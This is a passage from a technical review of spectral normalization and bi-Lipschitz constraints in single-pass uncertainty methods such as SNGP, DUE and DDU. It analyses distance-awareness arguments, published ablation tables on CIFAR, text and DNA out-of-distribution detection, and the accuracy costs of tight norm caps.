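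2⟨Δy, Δu⟩ ≥ (2mM‖Δu‖² + 2‖Δy‖²)/(m + M).

For m = 0.5, M = 2 and ‖Δu‖ = 1, this can hold only if ‖Δy‖ is between 0.5 and 2. *LOInK* (2026) allows m and M to be learned. It uses BiLipNet for inverse kinematics, which means finding joint positions that put a robot's hand where it should be.

| | Contractive blocks with rearranged pixels | BiLipNet | BLNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constants hold | If the true layer norms respect a cap below 1 | For all weights | For all weights, once the optimization has converged |
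| Share of an upper limit of 50 reached at a jump | 32.5% (spectral normalization alone) | 6.8% | 99.9% |
| Dimensions | Output as large as input | Output as large as input | Output as large as input in the basic version |
| Main cost | Channels quadruple at each halving | About 1.5 times the parameters, and more memory for convolutions | An optimization for every input |
| Largest image dataset | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST; a variant of CIFAR-100 with the partial version |

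Each of these designs produces at least 3,072 features for a CIFAR-10 image. An output layer could use all of them, but fitting a Gaussian to each class would then require covariance matrices with 9.4 million entries, compared with 410,000 for 640 features. For a larger image with 150,528 values, each matrix would have 23 billion entries.

Adding a layer that reduces the 3,072 features to 640 removes the lower bound for the whole network, however good the certificate for the earlier part is. The certificate even makes it easy to construct collapsed inputs. If the certified part has M = 2 and the last layer is linear, we can move a photograph's features by 100 in a direction that the last layer erases, then invert the certified part. The resulting input is at least 50 away from the photograph but has identical final features.

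## From preserved distances to usable uncertainty

The fourth premise of the argument is that feature distance usefully measures how unfamiliar an input is. This can fail even if the first three premises hold, making the network bi-Lipschitz with known constants m and M. The bounds may be too loose to rank inputs correctly, or they may control the wrong kind of distance.

### What distance awareness requires

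Liu and colleagues motivate the use of distance with a worst-case argument. The training data provide no evidence about labels outside their domain, so an adversary could choose those labels to make the classifier's predictions as bad as possible. The best defence is to weight the classifier's prediction by the probability that the input belongs to the domain, and to give the remaining weight to a uniform distribution over the classes. If a classifier with ten classes assigns 90% probability to its answer, but the input has a 50% chance of belonging to the domain, the final probability for that answer should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

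They propose to judge domain membership by distance. A model is distance-aware if some summary of its prediction, such as the variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x)),

where d(x) is the distance from x to the training data and v is a monotonic function.

They define d(x) as the average distance to all training examples, which gives odd results when the data form separate groups. Suppose half the examples lie at −10 and half at 10. The average distance is 10 at both groups but also at 0, where there are no data, so a distance-aware model would have to be equally uncertain at all three points. The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), averages squared distances instead. That average is 200 at each group and 100 at 0, so the model would have to be less uncertain at 0 than at either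 group.

Both papers give the Gaussian process as a model that satisfies the definition, but in this example its variance is low at the groups and high between them. This behaviour is sensible, so the definition is at fault. Distance to the nearest training example describes the variance better, though still not exactly, because the variance also depends on how many examples are nearby. With the similarity function given earlier and no noise, an input at distance 1 from a single example has a variance of 0.63, while an input at distance 1.1 from each of two examples on opposite sides has a variance of only 0.45.

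### When the order of distances survives

A bi-Lipschitz extractor can reverse the order of two distances whose ratio is below M/m, including distances to the nearest training example. So even an output layer that measured nearest distances perfectly in feature space would not make the whole network distance-aware.

Let an unfamiliar input lie at distance d from its nearest training example and a familiar one at a smaller distance e.

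1. Every training example is at least d away from the unfamiliar input. Its nearest feature distance is therefore at least md.
2. Some training example is e away from the familiar input. Its nearest feature distance is therefore at most Me, even if a different example is nearest in feature space.
3. The order is certain to survive if md > Me, which means d/e > M/m.

The earlier example of a map that stretches one axis and shrinks the other shows that no weaker condition is enough.

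Four blocks have a worst-case distortion of 2.2 when α = 0.1, 81 when α = 0.5 and 130,321 when α = 0.9. If a familiar image is 5 away from its nearest training image, an unfamiliar image is guaranteed a higher score only if it is more than 11 away for α = 0.1, 405 for α = 0.5 or 651,605 for α = 0.9. Two CIFAR-sized images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are never more than about 55 apart, so only the requirement for α = 0.1 can be met.

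With a distortion of 81, the guarantee can cover only familiar images within 0.68 of a training image. A distance of 0.68 means a typical difference of about 3 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel value, so these images are near-duplicates. With a distortion of 130,321, the guarantee covers only exact copies, because distinct images differ by at least one step in one value, or about 0.004, which limits d/e to about 14,100.

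With 12 blocks, as in the Wide ResNet, the distortion bound passes that limit once α exceeds about 0.38. Even at α = 0.1 the bound is 11.1, so the distance required in the example is 55.6, slightly more than is possible. At realistic depth, the guarantee is therefore almost useless for ranking images, although a trained network may distort distances much less than the bound allows.

Liu and colleagues also prove that SNGP's prediction approaches equal probabilities as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. The result holds for any positive m, however small, so it gives no useful distance at which predictions should become uncertain. With m = 0.0001, an input may have to be 30,000 away before its features are 3 away. A shorter length scale would make predictions uncertain at smaller distances, but could also make them uncertain for familiar inputs.

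The proof also uses the exact similarity function, while SNGP approximates it with a finite number of random cosine features. Because cosines repeat, the approximate similarity keeps fluctuating at large distances instead of fading. Smith, who co-wrote DUE, adds that with enough training data this approximation becomes confident everywhere, even far from the data. DUE avoids this problem by using learned reference points.

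SNGP's class probabilities also depend on more than distance. For two classes, it divides the score for a class by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, before converting it into a probability. An unfamiliar input with a score of 4 and a variance of 10 gets a probability of 86%, while a familiar but ambiguous one with a score of 0.5 and almost no variance gets 62%, so ranking inputs by probability can give a different order from ranking them by distance. Liu and colleagues consider it useful to combine distance from the class boundary, which identifies ambiguous inputs, with distance from the data, which identifies unfamiliar ones.

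### Pixel distance and meaning

The ordering condition assumes that unfamiliar inputs are farther from the training data than familiar ones. In pixel distance, this can be false.

Suppose a black-and-white image shows a 1 as a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide. Shifting the stroke two pixels sideways changes 80 pixels, so the new image is √80 ≈ 8.9 away from the original. Adding a bar 6 pixels long and 2 thick at the top turns the 1 into a 7 but changes only 12 pixels, a distance of √12 ≈ 3.5. If the original is the only training example, the shifted 1 should look familiar and the 7 unfamiliar, but the 7 is closer to the original in pixel distance.

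To correct the ranking, the extractor must shrink the shift relative to the bar by a factor of more than 2.6. A network with a distortion of at most 2.2 cannot do this, so it will always rank the 7 as more familiar. A network with a distortion bound of 81 could rank them correctly, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will. Tightening the bounds makes feature distances follow pixel distances more closely, even where pixel distance is misleading.

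A blank image can also look more familiar than a real photograph. Suppose the training data are photographs of gravel in which every pixel value varies independently around the same grey with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new photograph of this kind is about 15.7 away from each training image, while a frame of uniform grey from a covered lens is only about 11.1 away. A feature extractor that preserved every distance exactly would therefore make the grey frame look normal. The pixels of real photographs aren't independent, but smooth images can still be closer to the training data for the same reason.

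### Contraction and expansion

In 2020, Liu and colleagues argued that bi-Lipschitz features usually preserve differences in meaning rather than pixel distance, because the upper bound dampens meaningless changes and the lower bound retains meaningful ones. This argument works only if the distance in the bounds already reflects meaning, since both bounds apply to every change. A lower bound that makes the features respond to the added bar also makes them respond to the shift.

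In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues distinguish the surface distance between two inputs, such as pixel distance, from the semantic distance between their meanings. Contraction occurs when the semantic distance is smaller than the surface distance, as with the shifted 1, and expansion occurs when it is larger, as with the added bar or when the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. They argue that bounds on surface distance still provide a basic, though looser, guarantee for semantic distance.

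Let r be the semantic distance between two inputs divided by their surface distance. Bounds of m and M on surface distance then become bounds of m/r and M/r on semantic distance. (The paper describes r as large under contraction, when it is in fact small; inverting the ratio fixes this.)

The result is weak because r differs from pair to pair. For any single pair, a positive lower constant exists whenever the two inputs have different features, so the result adds little to the statement that they don't collapse. Constants that hold for all pairs require limits on r, and the distortion bound becomes M/m times the largest r divided by the smallest. Suppose the shift has a semantic distance of 0.1 and the change of digit has a semantic distance of 1. The two values of r then differ by a factor of 26, which raises a distortion bound of 2.2 to about 58. If the shift didn't change the meaning at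 all, no finite upper constant would work.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues sketch a definition of semantic distance. They describe each example by attributes, such as the objects in an image or the camera angle, and add up the differences, weighted by importance. They also add products of differences, which can make the result invalid as a distance. Changing two attributes by 2 each gives a product of 4, but making the change in two equal steps gives only 1 + 1, so a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Leaving out the products solves this, but spectral normalization still does not take the attributes or their weights as input.

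### Global and local guarantees

Liu and colleagues compare spectral normalization with data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples. They claim that spectral normalization gives a guarantee over the entire input space, while augmentation gives one only near the training data. They expect the local guarantee to be stronger because experts choose which changes the network should ignore and which it should notice.

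The ordering condition shows one way augmentation can help. If the training set contains the 1 in every position, the shifted 1 has e = 0, and the 7 is certain to look less familiar at any finite distortion. This is guaranteed only for the copies included in training. For other inputs, training only encourages the desired response. AugMix, the method Liu and colleagues test, alters images while keeping their labels, so it mainly teaches the network what to ignore. The chosen changes can also be wrong for the task. Rotation, which Liu and colleagues give as an example of a change that preserves meaning, turns a 6 into a 9 at 180 degrees.

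For normalization, the word "global" rests on a proposition that requires contractive branches and as many features as input dimensions. The networks in their experiments don't meet these conditions:

- Their CIFAR network reduces the dimension and uses a coefficient of 6.
- In BERT, they normalize only one dense layer after the transformer, with a coefficient of 0.95. They leave the transformer layers alone because pre-training already seems to preserve distances well and further regularization might harm performance.
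- Their network for DNA sequences has a coefficient of 10, a max-pooling layer and no residual connections.

Networks that reduce dimension have no global guarantee against collapse. At most, normalization globally limits how much the chosen layers can stretch distances.

### A bias against collapse

A more defensible claim is that the scheme makes harmful collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Smith takes this view in his thesis, treating the scheme as regularization that the proof motivates but doesn't strictly justify. He keeps the name "bilipschitz" because the literature uses it, but acknowledges that it is technically inaccurate.

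Distorting distances can lower a classifier's training loss. The usual loss keeps falling as the score for the correct class grows. With two classes, for example, raising that score from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005. Liu and colleagues explain that training can raise the score by greatly stretching the directions that separate the classes. Other differences then become negligible by comparison, even if the network never erases them. Capping the layer norms limits this stretching, and the skip connections carry the other differences forward unless a branch learns to cancel them. This could help with inputs that occur in practice, even though an adversary could still construct collapsed pairs.

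To support this explanation, an experiment would first have to show that the cap is active, since a coefficient of 6 changes nothing if no layer's norm would exceed 6 without it. The experiment should vary only the cap, keeping the architecture, output layer and training data fixed. It should also measure feature distances directly. If the explanation is right, the cap should move unfamiliar inputs farther from the training features relative to familiar ones. A higher AUROC without such a change would suggest another cause, such as a better classifier. The benefit should also be larger for output layers that use distances than for an ordinary one.

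Preserving more of the differences between inputs may not always help, however. Liu and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis score, which measures distance to each class while allowing for the spread of the features, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 much less well in their Gaussian-process models than in an ordinary network. They suspect that the features had retained information about image backgrounds. The drop was almost as large without spectral normalization, so the constraint was probably not the main cause. Still, the result illustrates how preserving irrelevant differences could make a distance score worse.

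## Experiments that switch the constraint on and off

An ablation tests whether spectral normalization improves uncertainty estimates by training the same network with and without it. Some of the most striking published results don't come from ablations. The ablations that isolate normalization mostly find little effect on photographs and clearer gains on text and DNA sequences, but the argument for a lower bound doesn't cover the networks used for text and DNA.

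### The comparison in the DUE paper

The largest reported benefit came when van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced VGG-19 with a normalized Wide ResNet in SV-DKL, a deep-kernel model that places the reference points of its Gaussian process on a grid. AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.498 to 0.959. The same replacement raised the AUROC of GPDNN, a second model whose reference points can move freely, from 0.876 to 0.958. GPDNN with the normalized Wide ResNet is essentially DUE.

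Because the architecture changes too, neither comparison isolates the effect of normalization. Other results in the paper suggest that normalization accounts for a modest share of the improvement. A standard Wide ResNet with neither normalization nor a Gaussian process scored 0.932, about two thirds of the way from 0.876 to 0.958. The scores of the two VGG-19 models also differed by 0.378, although both models classified nearly 94% of the images correctly. The chance-level score therefore seems to reflect a poor match between SV-DKL and VGG-19 more than a general property of unconstrained networks.

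The paper's two-moons figure has the same weakness because it compares DUE with a Gaussian process on a plain fully connected network, which lacks both the skip connections and the normalization.

### SNGP with and without normalization

In a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a network of 12 residual layers with a Gaussian-process output on two toy datasets, once with spectral normalization and once without. Without it, the uncertainty still depended strongly on the distance from the boundary between the classes, and a cluster of unfamiliar points got low uncertainty. Adding spectral normalization made the uncertainty look much like that of an exact Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs. Both networks had skip connections, so skip connections alone were not enough in this example. However, the evidence consists of plots, and the inputs have only two dimensions.

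The difference disappears on photographs. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of Wide ResNet-28-10, with and without spectral normalization, and with either a softmax output or a Gaussian process. The table shows the mean AUROC over ten random seeds, with the reported spread.

| Training data / unfamiliar data | Softmax, off | Softmax, on | Gaussian process, off | Gaussian process, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
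| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.946 ± 0.005 | 0.945 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.006 | 0.960 ± 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.893 ± 0.001 | 0.894 ± 0.002 | 0.902 ± 0.002 | 0.902 ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.799 ± 0.020 | 0.798 ± 0.023 | 0.835 ± 0.021 | 0.846 ± 0.019 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.795 ± 0.001 | 0.793 ± 0.003 | 0.797 ± 0.001 | 0.798 ± 0.001 |

The Gaussian process accounts for nearly all of SNGP's advantage over the standard network. Normalization changes the AUROC by at most 0.011, which is less than the spread between seeds. The paper bolds SNGP's 0.960 as the best single-model result in its column, although the version without normalization reached 0.964. A gradient penalty with the same output layer scored lower than both, at 0.939.

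Liu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 ablation with Monte Carlo dropout, with ensembles and with AugMix, the data augmentation method. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data and a Gaussian-process output, normalization lowered the AUROC slightly each time:

| Setting | Gaussian process, off | Gaussian process, on |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| With dropout | 0.960 | 0.953 |
| Ensemble | 0.970 | 0.967 |
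| With AugMix | 0.978 | 0.976 |

These drops are too small to show that normalization does harm, and the settings may share some trained networks. But if normalization helped, four drops out of four would be unlikely. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the direction of the effect depends on the output layer. With dropout, normalization raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.840 under the Gaussian process and lowered it from 0.800 to 0.781 under softmax.

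Calibration on the CIFAR datasets follows the same pattern. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the expected calibration error was 0.153 for the standard network and 0.150 with spectral normalization. Adding the Gaussian process reduced the error to 0.100 without spectral normalization and 0.099 with it.

Liu and colleagues report accuracy and calibration for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but not OOD detection. With a softmax output, spectral normalization raised the calibration error on clean images from 0.032 to 0.079 and lowered it on corrupted images from 0.103 to 0.074. This pattern would appear if normalization simply made the network less confident on all images, because standard networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted ones. With a Gaussian process output, normalization lowered the error slightly, from 0.017 to 0.013 on clean images and from 0.049 to 0.045 on corrupted ones.

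The CIFAR ablation might miss a benefit to feature distances, because its uncertainty score is the highest class probability, which reflects more than distance. Liu and colleagues report a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.984, with a Dempster–Shafer score, which also accounts for how large the class scores are. Changing the score therefore had a larger effect than switching normalization on or off.

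### Gains on text and DNA sequences

In the text experiment, a BERT model sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 categories and must flag requests that belong to none of them. In the genomics experiment, a convolutional network learns to recognize 10 classes of bacteria from short DNA sequences, and 60 classes discovered later serve as the unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues again averaged the results over ten seeds.

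| Measure | Softmax, off | Softmax, on | Gaussian process, off | Gaussian process, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, AUROC | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Text, accuracy | 96.5% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Genomics, AUROC | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| Genomics, accuracy | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.7% |

Spectral normalization improves detection in all four comparisons. On DNA, it raises the detection score by 0.018 with either type of output, about as much as the Gaussian process does. Even so, the best single model fails to separate many unknown bacteria from known ones.

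These gains are hard to attribute to the lower bound, because the genomics network has no residual connections and Liu and colleagues normalized only one dense layer after BERT's transformer.

A better classifier may explain part of the genomics result. Normalization reduced the classification error there from 15.6% to 14.4% and the calibration error from 0.049 to 0.025, which suggests that it worked as ordinary regularization against overfitting. This explanation doesn't fit the text result under softmax, where accuracy fell while the AUROC rose. But the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection, also fell, from 0.757 to 0.733. Under the Gaussian process, this area rose from 0.831 to 0.880, so the evidence for a benefit on text is stronger with that output.

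### Architecture against normalization in DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-28-10 and VGG-16 with and without spectral normalization, 25 times each. They scored every network in several ways, including DDU's feature density and the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

| Training data / unfamiliar data | Network | Density, off | Density, on | Entropy, off | Entropy, on |
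|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | VGG-16 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.868 | 0.866 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
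| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.774 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | VGG-16 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.766 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, replacing VGG-16 with an unnormalized Wide ResNet raises the density score by 0.068, and adding normalization raises it by another 0.018. The total gain of 0.086 is close to the 0.082 difference between the two GPDNN models in the DUE paper. The two comparisons use different output layers and VGG networks, but the similar gains suggest that architecture accounts for most of the improvement in the DUE paper too.

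Normalization barely changes the density scores of VGG-16. This fits the theory that a cap can protect distances only if a skip connection carries the input forward. Mukhoti and colleagues also describe the difference between the two Wide ResNets as minimal. They suggest that the skip connections, which make the features sensitive to the input, matter more than the smoothness that normalization adds.

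The comparison doesn't fully support their conclusion, because VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet differ in more than skip connections. The Wide ResNet is also deeper and classifies CIFAR-10 more accurately (96.0% against 93.6%). An experiment that tests skip connections alone would have to remove them from an otherwise unchanged network.

"Minimal" is also a poor description of the CIFAR-100 results. With Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, normalization raises the density score by 0.050. With SVHN, it raises the entropy score by 0.080 but leaves the density score unchanged. This is the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result against SVHN, where the density score improves more than the entropy score, as one would expect if normalization helped by preserving distances.

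The gain of 0.080 also conflicts with the SNGP ablation. Liu and colleagues used the same network and the same two datasets with a softmax output, and got 0.799 without spectral normalization and 0.798 with it. They scored inputs by the highest class probability instead of the entropy, but the two scores usually rank inputs similarly.

Other changes to the network may explain the conflict. Mukhoti and colleagues replace the strided convolutions on DDU's shortcuts with average pooling, so that every pixel affects the output, and they replace ReLU with leaky ReLU. If the networks without normalization lack these changes, the ablation also measures their effect. The accuracies hint that it does. On CIFAR-100, the normalized Wide ResNet is 0.72 percentage points more accurate than the unnormalized one, with reported errors of 0.06. The corresponding difference in the SNGP ablation is 0.1 points,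 with a spread of about 0.3. The coefficient may also matter, since Liu and colleagues used 6 on CIFAR and Mukhoti and colleagues chose 3 in at least one experiment.

### Other evidence for DDU

To support the constraint, Mukhoti and colleagues also offer several results that compare different architectures. On Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones, feature density separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.714 for LeNet (a small early convolutional network), 0.890 for VGG-16 and 0.999 for a normalized ResNet-18. In their two-moons experiment, the network that failed lacked both skip connections and normalization.

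The Dirty-MNIST experiment does include a check for collapse. If a clothing image had the same features as a digit image, it would also have the same density, so the density histograms of the two datasets would overlap. Mukhoti and colleagues found no overlap for the normalized ResNet-18, which rules out exact collapse between the images they tested. Testing an unnormalized ResNet-18 would show whether normalization was responsible.

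The same problem affects ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult images from outside ImageNet's usual classes. In the published DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.713 for a normalized ResNet-50, 0.731 for a wider one and 0.543 for VGG-16. The preprint gives 0.594, 0.632 and 0.517 for the same three networks. Both versions list identical accuracies, so the difference probably comes from the evaluation rather than retraining. For the ResNet-50, the difference is about 0.12, which is larger than any effect of normalization in the ablation.

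The published version also compares fitting the density with a separate covariance matrix for each class and with a single matrix shared by all classes. The shared matrix did better when SVHN was the unfamiliar dataset, and separate matrices did better in every other case. A ranking of feature extractors based on SVHN alone may therefore depend on how the density was fitted.

### Varying the strength of the constraint

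An on/off comparison tests the constraint at only one strength, which may be too weak or too strong. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied the regularization strength in single-pass methods, including DUQ, SNGP and DDU. They found that for some regularization techniques, strength correlated only weakly with OOD detection and calibration.

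If preventing collapse were the main reason these methods work, a stronger constraint should improve detection, at least until it starts to damage the classifier. The weak correlation is evidence against this explanation but doesn't refute it, because detection that first improves and then worsens as the constraint tightens could also produce a correlation near zero.

Postels and colleagues consider OOD detection an incomplete test because a detector can do well at it without predicting the classifier's mistakes. For example, a detector based on the typical colours of house numbers could separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 but couldn't identify which blurred animal photographs the classifier would get wrong. They therefore gradually degraded the test images and measured whether uncertainty rose as accuracy fell. They also tested the methods on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every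 pixel, using street scenes and images from a driving simulator. The methods could handle these larger tasks and detected OOD inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated on the altered images.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that the expressiveness of the feature extractor is crucial and that constraints against collapse can worsen the trade-off between OOD generalization (still classifying altered inputs correctly) and OOD detection (flagging them). For example, to classify a foggy photograph of a dog, the network should ignore the fog, but to flag the photograph, its features have to record the fog. A constraint that preserves every difference favours flagging, even where the classifier would have been right.

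Charpentier and colleagues also report that uncertainty estimates can improve significantly when the feature extractor and the uncertainty layer are not trained as one unit. This may explain why DUE scored so low without the constraint. Deep kernel learning trains both parts together with an objective that favours collapse, whereas DDU's density is not used in training. If this explanation is right, normalization should help DUE more than DDU. Testing this would require an unnormalized Wide ResNet with DUE's output layer.

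### Detection without the constraint

Some methods do well without limiting how far the network can stretch or shrink distances. IsoMax+, for example, changes only the loss. It learns one prototype per class and trains the network to place each example's features, scaled to a standard length, near the prototype of the correct class. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.918 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the best result of any single model and clearly above SNGP's 0.902. It did much worse when trained on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.786 against CIFAR-10, with accuracy 3 points below the standard network's. Its confidence was also far too low on both datasets.

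Postels and colleagues describe a family of methods that counter feature collapse by preserving information about the input instead of distances between inputs. Their method, MIR, adds a second network to reconstruct the input from the features. If two different photographs had identical features, this network would give both the same reconstruction, and at least one would be wrong. Penalizing reconstruction errors pushes the features to keep enough detail to tell inputs apart, but doesn't require far-apart inputs to stay far apart. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish individual images, has a similar effect.

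The unnormalized Wide ResNet's score of 0.961 shows that even plain feature density can work without normalization. This undermines one of Mukhoti and colleagues' arguments for the constraint. In 2020, Postels and others reported an AUROC of 0.74 on the same two datasets for feature density on an unconstrained ResNet, and Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this low score partly to the missing constraint. But their own unconstrained network scored 0.22 higher, so something else must account for most of the gap, such as the architecture, the training or the way the density was estimated.

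### Why the results differ

If skip connections already prevent most harmful collapse, adding normalization to a residual network can't improve much. The results for the two Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, as does Smith and colleagues' finding that residual branches often contract the differences between familiar images even without normalization. But it doesn't explain why a residual network without normalization failed in Liu and colleagues' toy experiments, or why normalization helped in the DNA experiments, which used no skip connections.

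The networks with and without spectral normalization in the CIFAR ablation may have been almost the same, because a cap of 6 may rarely have been active and batch normalization could undo it where it was. Spectral normalization had a larger effect in the text experiment, which used a coefficient of 0.95. But it also helped on DNA with a coefficient of 10, so whether a cap matters depends on both the coefficient and how large the norms would grow without it.

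**The choice of unfamiliar data.** House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in so many ways that a network could lose most of the differences and still detect the house numbers. An AUROC of 0.96 also leaves little room for improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because normalization also made no difference on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was about 0.9. That pair may be a poor test too, because its images differ mainly in what they show, and preserving pixel distances need not help a network tell different subjects apart.

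A classifier is most likely to discard differences that don't help it identify a class, and neither dataset targets these. A better test might use familiar animals in colours that never occur in training. A classifier that relies on shape could give such an image the same features as a normally coloured one, which is the failure the constraint is supposed to prevent.

If the spreads in the SNGP ablation are standard deviations, the difference between two averages on CIFAR-100 against SVHN has a standard error of about 0.009. With ten seeds, a standard significance test would then detect a true effect of 0.025 about 80% of the time and would often miss a smaller one, so the observed gain of 0.011 could be real or due to chance. Results vary much less on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the detectable effect is about 0.003, so ten seeds were enough to rule out all but a very small benefit.

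### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would use one residual architecture and vary the skip connections and the spectral-norm cap independently. The skip connections would be present or removed, and the cap would be absent or set to 6, 3 or 0.9, giving eight versions with the same pooling, activation functions and training. The network would have to be shallow enough to train without skip connections, because very deep networks often fail to. Batch normalization would go between the blocks, where it can't cancel the cap inside a branch. The researchers would also record how often the cap reduces a layer's weights.

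Researchers could compute both a density score and the highest class probability from each trained network, so that differences between the two scores couldn't come from different extractors. Training DUE's Gaussian process jointly with the same architecture would show whether joint training makes the spectral-norm cap more important. The unfamiliar data should include SVHN, CIFAR-100 and images with altered colours.

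If the AUROC depends mainly on the skip connections, removing them should lower it sharply, while the cap should have little effect as long as they are present. If the usual coefficients are too loose, the AUROC should change only once the cap is tight enough to reduce the weights. If the usual test data are poorly suited to showing the cap's effect, the cap should help with the altered colours but not with SVHN. Better accuracy could also produce any of these patterns, so the comparison should include networks with the same accuracy taken from different stages of training.

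The number of seeds needed depends on the dataset. Detecting an effect of 0.01 with 80% probability would require about 63 seeds per version if the standard deviation is 0.02, as it seems to be on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Eight versions would require about 500 trained networks. With a standard deviation of 0.005, as on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, five or six seeds per version would be enough, for a total of fewer than 50 networks.

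## What spectral normalization costs in accuracy, stability and compute

Researchers normally use coefficients of 3 to 6 for image networks, and in that range spectral normalization reduces accuracy only slightly and adds little computing time. The proof of the lower bound requires a coefficient below 1, which can reduce accuracy severely.

### Why a tight cap hurts a classifier

A tightly capped branch can barely change its input. For example, a residual branch might have two convolutions, each preceded by a ReLU, and no batch normalization. Training usually starts from He initialization, which scales random weights so that a ReLU and a convolution together preserve the length of a typical signal. The branch output is then about as long as the branch input. If a convolution initialized this way has equal numbers of input and output channels, its spectral norm is about 2√2 ≈ 2.83. A cap of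 c = 3 doesn't change its weights, but a cap of c = 0.9 multiplies them by 0.32. With both convolutions capped at 0.9, the branch output is only about 10% as long as the input.

The skip connection adds this weak output to the unchanged input. After 12 such blocks, the cosine similarity between the representation and the original input is still about 0.94, compared with about 0.02 when c = 3. Training moves the weights away from their random values, but the cap still limits how much each block can change its input. Liu and colleagues describe this effect in their 2020 tuning appendix, warning that a small c may shrink a block back to the identity.

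A tight cap also limits how well the network can separate classes. Suppose two photographs of dogs are 20 apart, while one of them is only 10 from a photograph of a cat. To make that dog and the cat ten times as far apart as the two dogs, the extractor must change the ratio of these distances by a factor of 20. One block can change it by at most (1 + α)/(1 − α), so 12 blocks need α to be at least 0.12. The distortion bound is then also at least 20, so an unfamiliar input is certain to look less familiar than another input only if it is more than 20 times as far from the training data. Better estimates of the spectral norm can't remove this conflict, because raising α lets the network separate classes better but also weakens the guarantee.

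How much distortion a classifier needs depends on its output layer. A linear layer can give no weight to the directions in which images of dogs differ from one another, so the extractor doesn't need to bring those images together. A Gaussian process measures distance in all directions and benefits more from compact classes. The overall scale of the features matters less. Liu and colleagues found SNGP fairly insensitive to the length scale of its Gaussian process, which they left at 2, and they suggest in their 2022 paper that the feature extractor adapts to it during training. In the 2020 experiments they also applied layer normalization to the features before the Gaussian process. This fixes the size of each feature vector, so differences in size alone don't reach the output layer.

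### Accuracy as the coefficient falls

Invertible residual networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests that a coefficient just below 1 need not reduce accuracy much. Tighter bounds reduce it more, and Liu and colleagues cite Behrmann and colleagues for the point that an overly strict bound makes networks generalize worse.

Wang and colleagues' SNGP models did much worse without batch normalization, and tightening the cap c from 0.95 to 0.35 lowered their accuracy by another 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. Restoring batch normalization at c = 0.95 raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 35 points, more than three times the loss from tightening the cap, so most of the loss came from the missing batch normalization.

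Part of the remaining accuracy loss comes from spectral normalization itself rather than from the bounds. Wang and colleagues call the method very conservative, and their BiLipNet was much more accurate with the same certified constants.

On small problems, a cap below 1 may not reduce accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on about 750 records from the Infant Health and Development Program, where the task is to predict how much a treatment would help each child. Every layer of the small residual extractor had a coefficient of 0.95. After 10% of the cases were removed at random, DUE's root-mean-square error was 0.91, compared with 1.14 for an ensemble of five networks with the same type of extractor. The cap didn't prevent accurate predictions, but DUE also has a different output layer, so the result doesn't show that the cap helped.

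### Choosing the coefficient

Liu and colleagues recommend a grid search over coefficients of 0.9, 1, 2 and so on to find the smallest one that keeps the original model's predictive performance. The 2022 version adds 0.95 to the grid. They consider values between 0.95 and 1 sufficient for dense layers but say that convolutions need larger ones, because the method controls a convolution's true norm imprecisely and because batch normalization and dropout may rescale a layer in unexpected ways.

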